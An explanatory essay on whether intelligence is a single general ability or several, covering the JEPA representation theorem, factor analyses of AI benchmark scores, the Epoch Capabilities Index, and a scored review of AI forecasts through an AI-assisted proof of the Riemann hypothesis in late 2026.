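In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (October 2026), Balestriero and LeCun asked when separately trained models must agree. Their theorem concerns JEPAs, the embedding-based models in LeCun's design. These JEPAs learn to give similar embeddings to pairs of inputs that count as views of the same thing, while a penalty keeps the embeddings spread out to prevent collapse.

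The theorem states that JEPAs trained separately on images, text or any other kind of data learn the same embedding, apart from a rotation, if:

1. All of them observe the same finite set of scenes.
2. Every observation identifies its scene, so no two scenes share a picture or a caption.
3. The training pairs connect the same scenes, equally often, in each kind of data.
4. Each model reaches the lowest possible loss for the whole world, not just for a sample of it.
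5. Only one embedding, apart from its rotations, reaches that loss.

Suppose the world has two beaches and two streets, and training pairs connect beach with beach and street with street. Each embedding is a single number, and the penalty requires the four numbers to average 0 and have a variance of 1. The loss is lowest when both beaches get 1 and both streets get −1, or the reverse. An image model and a language model that minimise this loss can therefore differ only in sign, which is a rotation under the theorem. The loss depends only on which scenes the pairs connect, so the pixels and words don't matter.

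Balestriero and LeCun call two captions of the same photograph "good views" and two fragments of one caption "bad views", because the fragments share the caption's wording as well as its scene. A language model trained on such fragments might use its single number to separate formal captions from chatty ones, and changing the number's sign would not make it match the images. Next-token prediction has a similar weakness, they argue, because it pairs the start of a document with its continuation, which has the same author and style. This part of the argument is informal, so they tested it.

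They trained text models on the texts of 940 million web images and measured their alignment with DINOv2, an image model from Meta, on the Wikipedia benchmark:

| Text model | Parameters | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA with good views | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Next-token prediction, same texts | 109 million | 0.111 |
| JEPA with bad views, same texts | 109 million | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |
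| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |

The small JEPA scored higher than every language model Balestriero and LeCun tried, but its score of 0.184 still means that it shared, on average, fewer than two of each item's ten neighbours with DINOv2. Training with good views also took far fewer examples. The JEPA reached 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples, while next-token prediction reached 0.111 after 900 million, about 42 times as many. Each JEPA sample contained three texts, so next-token prediction used about 14 times as much text. Both differences could be smaller, because Balestriero and LeCun didn't score the next-token model earlier in its training, when it may already have reached a similar score.

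Good views require someone to know which texts describe the same scene. For each web image, two of the three texts came from an image captioner trained on images paired with text. In a smaller test, replacing these captions with a paraphrase that used no image lowered alignment from 0.107 to 0.060. The win over the 72-billion-parameter model therefore depends partly on information from images. The comparison between the three small models is fairer because they used identical texts, although the researchers tuned the settings only for good views. No experiment met the theorem's conditions exactly, because a caption never captures everything in a photograph.

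The theorem supports a unified account because one objective, applied separately to images and text, leads to the same representation without any module to connect them. But the experiments suggest that scale isn't the only cause. Scale did help: a smaller JEPA's score rose from 0.034 when trained on a small set of captions to 0.125 when trained on the texts of 50 million web images. With the same texts and network size, however, training with good views scored two thirds higher than next-token prediction. Choosing which inputs count as views of the same thing adds an inductive bias that a larger model doesn't automatically have.

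The theorem also covers only representations. Two models could represent a kitchen identically, while only one of them could plan a meal in it.

Some critics doubt that alignment reveals anything about reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that it may partly reflect chance correlations, which become more numerous as models grow. The agreement about neighbours survived Gröger and colleagues' shuffling test, which answers the simplest version of this worry. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but rejects the inference to an underlying reality, partly because Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument assumes that each sense captures every event without loss. Photographs and captions also both depend on what people choose to photograph and describe, so models could converge on human interests as well as on the world.

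### Predicting brain activity

Huh and colleagues cite brains as further evidence, since brains and networks both have to find structure in images, sounds and words. To compare them, researchers record a brain's responses to images or sentences and give a network the same material. They fit a weighted sum of the network's internal activity to the recordings, then test how well it predicts the brain's responses to new material. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks that were better at recognising objects also better predicted activity in monkeys' higher visual cortex. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found a similar relationship between how well language models predicted the next word and how well they predicted brain responses to language.

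*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that, if the hypothesis is right, larger models, models trained on more tasks and models trained on several kinds of data should all match brains better. The fitting method makes these predictions easier to meet than they look. Gröger and colleagues cite work showing that a fit with very many adjustable weights can inflate the score of a model that isn't especially brain-like. Even a fair match would not show which objective the brain optimises.

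Neuroscientists disagree about whether prediction amounts to explanation. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others have released or begun building large networks trained directly on brain data, and hope that more data will keep improving them. In November 2026, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether such models will help explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation must include the body.

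A network could predict a brain area's activity but compute it differently from the brain, just as someone with a long record of tides can predict the next high tide without knowing about the moon. A network that predicts well can still help researchers find an explanation, because they can run thousands of experiments on it and repeat the most informative ones in a living brain. But a network trained on brain recordings is weaker evidence for a common principle than one trained on text or images, because its designers built it to fit the brain.

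### The general factor in benchmark scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that this has a single cause, general intelligence (g). Researchers have found the same pattern in AI models' benchmark scores.

One way to measure it is principal component analysis, which looks for a few weighted sums of the scores that capture most of the differences between models. Here are four invented models:

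| Model | Knowledge | Coding | Vision | Average | Coding minus vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 50 | 40 | −20 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 70 | 60 | −20 |
| D | 80 | 90 | 70 | 80 | 20 |

The mean score on each test is 50. Squaring every score's distance from 50 and adding the results gives 6,800, the total variation. If each model's three scores were all equal to its average, the total would be 6,000. The average therefore accounts for 6,000/6,800, or 88% of the variation. No other weighted sum does better, so this is the first component. The remaining 12% is the difference between coding and vision, which is the second component. (Researchers usually put the tests on a common scale first, so that one with widely spread scores doesn't dominate.)

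Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation in models' benchmark scores, compared with 40 to 50% in people's test scores. They thought the similarity of the benchmarks might have inflated the figure and declined to call the factor "artificial general intelligence". *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) all found even larger shares.

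| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96, counting different settings of one model separately | 12 | 79% |

The methods differ, so the shares are only roughly comparable. The shares also partly reflect the passage of time, because newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each benchmark, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment using a slightly different measure, and the share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with so few models, Zhu's data are also consistent with no fall.

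Including weak models also makes scores look more uniform, because weak models do badly on nearly everything, while strong ones differ in what they are good at. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) used the participation ratio, the measure of independent directions that HRM's designers applied to brain activity. The ratio was 2.1 for 295 models on 12 benchmarks, but 4.8 for the better half of the models.

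Researchers disagree about what lies beneath the general factor. Zhu cites earlier studies that found three or eight factors. *BenchScope* (2026) found that only the first two components remained stable when the selection of models changed. When Krakauer removed the first component, the remaining correlations between benchmarks averaged −0.24, which Krakauer takes as a sign of specialised abilities hidden by the general factor. But removing the common part of five almost equally weighted tests produces an average correlation of about −0.25 by itself, because the remainders must add up to roughly zero. The two pairs of benchmarks that stayed positively correlated are more informative: competition mathematics with advanced science, and simpler mathematics problems with programming.

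*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a broader collection of benchmarks created since 2023. The first component accounted for about half the variation in scores. The second, which was only borderline significant, gave positive weights to tests of agents that use computers and negative weights to tests of video understanding and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI links this to Anthropic's focus on agents that write code.

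### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

New models often skip old benchmarks, and old models score close to zero on new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts them on one scale by estimating a capability C for every model and a difficulty D for every benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

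A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope a determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

Suppose a is always 1 and an easy test has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 50% on it, so the model's capability is 0. It scores 27% on a medium test, so that test's difficulty is 1. A new model scores 73% on the medium test, so its capability is 2. It scores 50% on a hard test, so that test's difficulty is also 2. We can now compare the two models, and the easy test with the hard one, even though the medium test is the only one both models took.

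With real data, no set of values fits every score exactly, so Ho and colleagues chose the values that minimised the sum of the squared errors and a penalty on extreme values. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI requires results on at least four benchmarks and scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. These numbers are meaningful only relative to each other.

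The index can't prove that there is a single general ability, because its formula assumes one. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number doesn't fully capture what a model can do. The formula's fit to real scores is better evidence. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, it accounted for 71% of the variation on average. But Claude models scored higher than predicted on a programming benchmark, and several scored lower than predicted on a benchmark that uses images, where Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted.

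Epoch AI also measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If each category measured an unrelated ability, the correlation between categories would be much lower.

### What else could produce one factor

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would give nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Psychologists have debated a similar question about people for more than a century.

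In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed that a general factor could arise without any general ability. Suppose a mind has 1,000 independent elements, and each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests then share about 250 elements, or half of what each one measures, so their correlation is about 0.5. With ten such tests, the first component accounts for

(1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10 = 55%

of the variation. If each test draws on 800 elements instead, the correlation rises to 0.8 and the share to 82%, which is as high as in most of the studies of LLMs. An LLM could fit this description if each benchmark used many of its learned mechanisms, such as those for reading instructions, recalling facts and continuing patterns.

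Another explanation is mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006. Abilities start out unrelated but help one another grow. In a simple version with two abilities, each settles at a personal limit plus half the level of the other:

reading = reading limit + 0.5 × arithmetic

arithmetic = arithmetic limit + 0.5 × reading

A child with limits of 6 for reading and 3 for arithmetic ends up with levels of 10 and 8. If the two limits are unrelated across children and vary equally, the final levels still correlate at 0.8, and the first component accounts for 90% of the variation. In an LLM, learning to program might similarly help with mathematics. Mutualism is closer to the single-framework view than Thomson's model is, because improving one ability improves others, but the abilities are still separate.

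Krakauer notes that both models accept the general factor as a statistical summary while denying that it is a single cause.

Differences in developers' budgets could also create the common factor, even if no ability helps another. A more expensive car usually has a better engine and brakes because the manufacturer spent more on both, although they work differently. An AI developer with a larger budget can buy more computation and training data for coding, mathematics and vision. If budgets cause four times as much variation in every score as everything else does, any two tests will have a correlation of 0.8. Adjusting for release date removes only part of this effect, because budgets also differ between developers releasing models at the same time.

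An experiment could distinguish these explanations better than more correlations would. Researchers could give one copy of a model extra training in programming, give another copy the same amount of ordinary training, and compare them on unrelated tests. If a single ability underlies all the tests, the programming training should raise every score. Thomson's model predicts gains only on tests that share elements with programming, and mutualism predicts gains where programming helps another ability grow. If each ability has to be trained separately, only the programming scores should rise.

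Failing to find several factors doesn't prove that there is only one, either. Zhu found that work-related benchmarks did not form a separate factor. Yet three factors predicted a model's score on a benchmark left out of the analysis better than its average on the other benchmarks did, accounting for 81% of the variation instead of 77%. The three factors did better with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but the average did better with methods based on decision trees.

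### Abilities that lag behind

A general factor describes how models differ, so it can't show that they all lack an ability. If the four invented models each scored 5 on a fourth test, the first component would still explain 88% of the variance, because their scores on that test wouldn't differ.

Models' ability to learn from experience may not improve along with their other abilities. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers. By July 2026, Epoch AI had seen little evidence that they learned from playing. On another new benchmark, MirrorCode, models worked alone for up to weeks to rebuild real programs, some with tens of thousands of lines of code, and the best model scored 56%. Skill at long programming tasks had not brought a similar ability to learn from repeated play.

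This is evidence against the strongest form of the "deep" account, in which raising one ability raises all the others. It is weaker evidence against the claim that one training procedure can produce every ability, because developers may not have trained models to learn in this way. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when leading models do badly on them, which could make weaknesses seem more common than they are.

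The reason scores on EBR-bench eventually rise will therefore matter as much as the scores. If they rise as models improve in general, without special training or a new memory system, a common ability becomes more plausible. If they rise only after developers add such training or memory, learning from experience looks more like a separate ability.

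## What each account predicted and what happened

Whether intelligence is one ability or many also affects how suddenly a machine could acquire it. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated this on the blog Overcoming Bias with Yudkowsky, who had earlier called intelligence a supersystem of parts. Hanson thought that ability comes from a very large number of tools and pieces of knowledge, and that no single discovery provides most of them. He therefore expected AI to improve gradually, and developers who copy and buy from one another to stay fairly close together. Yudkowsky thought the overall design mattered far more. He argued, as Byrnes later did, that the small evolutionary step from chimpanzees to people shows that a modest change in design can have enormous effects. He therefore thought a small team with the right design might leave the rest of the world behind within weeks, especially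 if its AI could improve itself.

Yudkowsky's two positions are consistent because a mind can have many parts and still have one design. He and Hanson disagreed about whether the parts would be developed together or one at a time.

When AlphaGo Zero appeared in 2017, Yudkowsky pointed out that a simple design had surpassed all human knowledge of Go within days. Hanson replied that Go is a narrow task, so the result is weak evidence about how many tools a broad intelligence needs. LLMs are a better test, and they support part of each position. One network now does work that Hanson expected to need many separate tools, but it learned from a huge amount of human writing, and developers spent vast sums to build it. No small team has pulled far ahead of the others. In November 2026, according to Epoch AI, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied.

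Hanson expected much slower progress than has occurred. In 2012 he reported asking AI experts how far their subfields had moved towards human-level ability over the previous 20 years. A typical answer was 5 to 10% of the way, which implies 200 to 400 years for the whole distance.

### Three shapes of progress

The theories behind the single-framework and several-algorithms views lead to different expectations about AI progress:

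| Account | Expected progress | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| General methods that use more computing power | Steady gains in most abilities | An important ability that stays flat despite far more computation |
| A missing core algorithm | LLMs keep some serious weaknesses, then a different system overtakes them suddenly and cheaply | An LLM that can do everything people can |
| Several distinct algorithms | Uneven gains, with some abilities stalled until developers add a part | A stalled ability that improves through scale alone |

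AIXI and the free energy principle are missing from the table because neither implies anything about how fast engineers will make progress.

Steady progress can look like a jump on a benchmark. Under the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, equal steps in a model's capability can raise its score from 5% to 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. A rise from 40% to 94% therefore reflects about the same gain in capability as a rise from 3% to 40%. The kind of sudden jump the second account describes would have to appear on many tests at once, after little extra spending.

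### What the critics of LLMs predicted

Byrnes makes the most extreme forecasts in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects that LLMs will never become superintelligent, meaning able to figure things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects this to hold even with more varied data, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and better harnesses. His test for AGI is whether an AI can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help.

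He expects AI that more closely resembles the learning algorithm of the cortex to succeed. He guesses that a single gaming graphics chip could train such a system from scratch to human level and run it at human speed. Training it would take a thousandth of the computation that developers were using to train LLMs in 2022. He also thinks that once the new approach does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research, which a team of 100 could complete in under four months. He says that *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence, assumes millions of person-years for the same step. He thinks AGI is "probably 5–25 years" away but has little confidence in those numbers.

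Byrnes says he doesn't defend the claim about LLMs or the hardware estimate in that essay. His argument from the human brain makes a better algorithm plausible, but it doesn't establish that one would need so little computation or research. The essay therefore makes precise forecasts but gives only part of the reasoning behind them.

In June 2026 Byrnes withdrew the word "plateau", which he had used in an older essay about LLMs. He compared LLMs to chess engines, which keep getting stronger but will never take over the world. On a test that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, a chess engine would stay at 50% however much its chess improved. He thinks LLMs may likewise keep improving at some things but will always be bad at others that matter. This claim is clearer, but rising benchmark scores no longer count against it unless they measure one of the missing abilities. He has named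 running a company as one such ability, and he also thinks LLMs will always be worse than people at the research needed to invent a new kind of AI.

In *A Bear Case*, from March 2025, the AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis made forecasts that are easier to check. He expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, and the pattern to continue through GPT-6. He predicted that reinforcement learning would not generalise much beyond tasks whose results are easy to verify, that longer reasoning would probably not lead to "math being solved", and that reports of AI making discoveries on its own would turn out to be misleading. He expected LLMs to become useful tools but not AGI, which he thought would come from another approach, probably in the 2030s. He added that if mathematics were solved, his other predictions might no longer hold.

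One of LeCun's predictions has clearly failed. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly about a year later. In January 2025 he predicted that within five years nobody sensible would use LLMs as the central component of an AI system. That prediction could still come true.

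Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake LLMs, which would make LLMs another example of the bitter lesson, but he gave no deadline. Marcus has made several predictions with deadlines. In December 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and translating any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

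### If AGI needs a new paradigm

Many people conclude from such criticism that AGI must be far away. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that this doesn't follow. He estimates the wait for a new paradigm with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for events about which we know little else. If t years have passed since the last such event, the chance of waiting more than x further years is

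t / (t + x)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of waiting more than three further years for an equally important advance is 9/(9+3), or 75%. That leaves a 25% chance that one comes within three years, rising to 50% within nine years. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance is 25% within about five years.

He also thinks a new paradigm would mature quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up and now have the data centres. As long as LLMs keep improving with scale, companies have little reason to switch. If LLMs stop improving, companies will try the alternatives already available, and progress will resume from about the same point. So the best forecast is to extend the current trend, even if LLMs are not the final design.

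The calculation is a reason not to be confident that AGI is remote, but it's a weak guide to when AGI will arrive. The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for the next advance as important as the transformer. The result also depends on the starting event. Alexander's own list of landmarks includes the reasoning models of 2024, and counting from those gives a 50% chance of another such advance within two years.

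Alexander and Byrnes both reject the idea that a new paradigm would mean a long, safe delay. Alexander expects the new paradigm to continue from roughly where LLMs stop, while Byrnes expects it to make existing trends irrelevant, because a system that trains on one graphics chip would not need the data centres that set today's pace. He estimates that tens of thousands of people or groups could then train a superintelligence.

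### The record to December 2026

People who expected fast progress have generally been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competition programming problems. The "80% time horizon" is how long people take to do tasks that the best model completes 80% of the time.

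| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
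| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that anyone who expected what they promised in six months to take 6 to 18 months would have done well. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

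*AI 2027* came closer than most, though it predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75% in July. Most of the scenario's accuracy came from extending trends, which doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence. Todd says he went wrong partly because he was unsure that the faster trend since 2024 would last, and set many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one.

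In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the previous one. Epoch AI described this as ahead of the earlier trend, in which the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra had scored 169, compared with 150 for GPT-5, and that 19-point gain is about as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Ruthenis had expected improvements to shrink, so the gain contradicts his view unless the index measures something unimportant. He had said that benchmark jumps would be meaningless, but the progress on open mathematical problems is harder to dismiss this way.

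Chollet's puzzles have a similar history. When ARC-AGI-2 came out in 2025, the leading LLMs scored a few percent, as HRM did soon afterwards. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%. The several-algorithms view can explain the earlier stall, but an LLM trained to reason for longer ended it, as o3 had on ARC-AGI-1.

The faster trend since 2024 could also support either account. It began around the time developers started using reinforcement learning to train LLMs to reason. Those who think intelligence needs several algorithms can say that developers added a missing part, while supporters of general methods can answer that this part was more learning and more computation, which is what Sutton recommends.

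Cars and robots are different, because people learn physical skills from so little experience. LeCun often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. In 2025, the driverless taxi company Waymo reported that over 56.7 million miles, its cars had a rate of serious-injury crashes 85% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. The company needed more than a decade of engineering and far more practice than any human driver gets. The video used to train V-JEPA 2 would fill about 170 years of a person's waking life. LeCun is right that these systems learn inefficiently, but this hasn't prevented cars from driving well.

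### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. The Millennium problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve something like one of them was about 2054. OpenAI's AI solved one, on the Navier-Stokes equations, in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude of another Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis.

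The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies that a standard estimate of the number of primes up to n can't be off by much more than √n. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and the estimate is off by only about 38,000, well below the square root of one trillion, which is one million.

Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that AI or people would solve any further Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that forecasts on the site Metaculus pointed to the 2040s in July and to 2035 just before the announcement. When asked, Claude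 gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window.

The proof adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov developed for a related problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. The method limits the size of a set by using a polynomial that has a repeated root at every point in the set. For example, a polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting a tenfold root as ten, so if it has a tenfold root at every point in a set, the set can contain at most 10 points.

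Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated root. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he had Claude work with him on combining two ideas in a simpler setting, then guided the work to a matching setting for the real problem. Claude proposed many of the steps from there, including how many times to repeat a construction that imitates a repeated root. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". They had worked together for months, and the timeline in his announcement runs from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to the full proof on 16 November.

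**How people checked it.** The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the 17.4 million lines of Lean the next day, after checking four things:

1. The formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, really is the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
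4. The proof is valid according to several proof checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false result, assuming standard set theory.

The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, roughly 1/230 of the original length, and this version also passed.

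A proof can be checked without anybody understanding it. One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that Alpöge's short outline "reads like it was written by an insane person". He had said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages.

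### Who or what deserves the credit

Supporters of general learning see a model helping to solve number theory's most famous problem, even though it wasn't built for number theory. Yudkowsky wrote that the methods should generalise to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compared the result to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of partly enriched uranium.

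Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the proof amazing but says that current AI could not have done it alone. He credits Alpöge's guidance, Lean, and Mathlib, whose two million lines of formal mathematics took people years to write. Few other fields have comparable resources. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, a brute-force success that didn't generalise to much else.

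He is probably right about the human guidance in this case. Quanta Magazine also says that the proof seems to have needed its human guide's expertise, unlike other recent AI results in mathematics. But OpenAI released hundreds of those other results in October, and most came from a single prompt, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. So human guidance may be necessary for the hardest problems at present, but it doesn't explain AI's progress in mathematics as a whole.

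Lean's contribution is harder to assess. It clearly made the result trustworthy. Aaronson notes that none of the AI results with Lean certificates had needed a retraction by then, while several without them had. But something else has to propose the steps that Lean checks. Lean may also have guided the search, a possibility Marcus raised about OpenAI's October results. Comparing the same model with and without Lean would show how much it guided the search.

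The comparison with Deep Blue is the weakest part of Marcus's argument. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude does mathematics, writes software and answers questions about almost anything. Claude's success in mathematics may still not carry over to other fields, but the reason would have to be how those fields provide feedback, since Claude isn't limited to one task.

Marcus and Yudkowsky agree more on this point than they seem to. Both think the method works where someone can test the answer, but they disagree about how much of the world's important work is like that. Companies can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's loss, but it takes years to find out whether a business strategy or a medical treatment was right. Williams says AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

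The proof also slightly weakens one of Byrnes's analogies. *Foom & Doom 1* explains how a simple core of intelligence could remain undiscovered by comparing it to the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved despite a $1 million prize. Byrnes also doubted that billions of dollars of investment would necessarily have produced a proof. Heavy investment in AI has now produced one. But that investment went into LLMs, and their success at mathematics doesn't show whether a better learning algorithm exists.

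### The forecasts scored

| Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hanson, 2012: progress rates that imply centuries to human level | Far too slow |
| LeCun, 2022: text alone will never teach a model that objects move with a table | Failed |
| AI researchers, 2024: AI solves a Millennium-type problem around 2054 | Failed by 28 years |
| Marcus, 2024: verifiable methods will help mathematics more than other fields | Right so far |
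| *A Bear Case*, 2025: gains shrink from GPT-5 to GPT-6 | Failed on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
| *A Bear Case*, 2025: longer reasoning probably won't solve mathematics | Mostly failed, though some famous problems remain open |
| *AI 2027*, 2025: superintelligence during 2027 | Not yet due, with progress at about 75% of the predicted pace |
| Marcus, 2024: AI won't manage eight of ten listed tasks | Due at the end of 2027 |
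| LeCun, 2025: nobody sensible will build AI around LLMs | Due in January 2030 |
| Sutton, 2025: learning from experience overtakes LLMs | No deadline |
| Byrnes, 2025: LLMs never reach superintelligence | Not refuted, and no date could confirm it |
| Byrnes, 2025: a successor needs one graphics chip and 0 to 30 person-years | Untestable until the successor exists |

The table leaves out one of Marcus's failed predictions. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics, in July 2025. Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus correctly predicted which field would benefit most from verification, but he underestimated how much it would benefit.

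Ruthenis had accepted in advance that AI solving mathematics might undermine his other predictions. He later argued that LLMs could automate formal mathematics without becoming generally intelligent, because checking a well-posed conjecture doesn't require them to invent new concepts. The distinction is reasonable, but it also means that failures in formal mathematics wouldn't support his view. His expectation that AI wouldn't make real discoveries has still done badly, because AI has solved some problems that experts had worked on for decades.

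Most of the forecasts that failed specified an ability and a date. Those that survive tend to concern an endpoint, such as superintelligence, or an algorithm that nobody has found, so their survival is little evidence of their quality. Byrnes's forecasts can still be tested. An LLM that built a billion-dollar company by itself would refute one, and a cheap brain-like system that quickly overtook LLMs would strongly support the other. But no result so far shows whether he is right or LLMs simply need more time.

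Several accounts also predict the same things. All of them can explain why AI advanced fastest in mathematics and programming. Supporters of general methods can attribute this to clear and plentiful rewards, which make reinforcement learning work best. Marcus can attribute it to the good symbolic tools in these fields, and Byrnes and Ruthenis can say that LLMs suit these kinds of task. Sutton, LeCun and Byrnes would each expect LLMs' failure to improve by playing Earthborne Rangers, which also fits the view that memory needs extra procedures.

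The accounts disagree more clearly about what will remove such weaknesses. One answer is more training, another is an added part such as a memory system, and Byrnes's answer is a different kind of AI that would cost far less to train.
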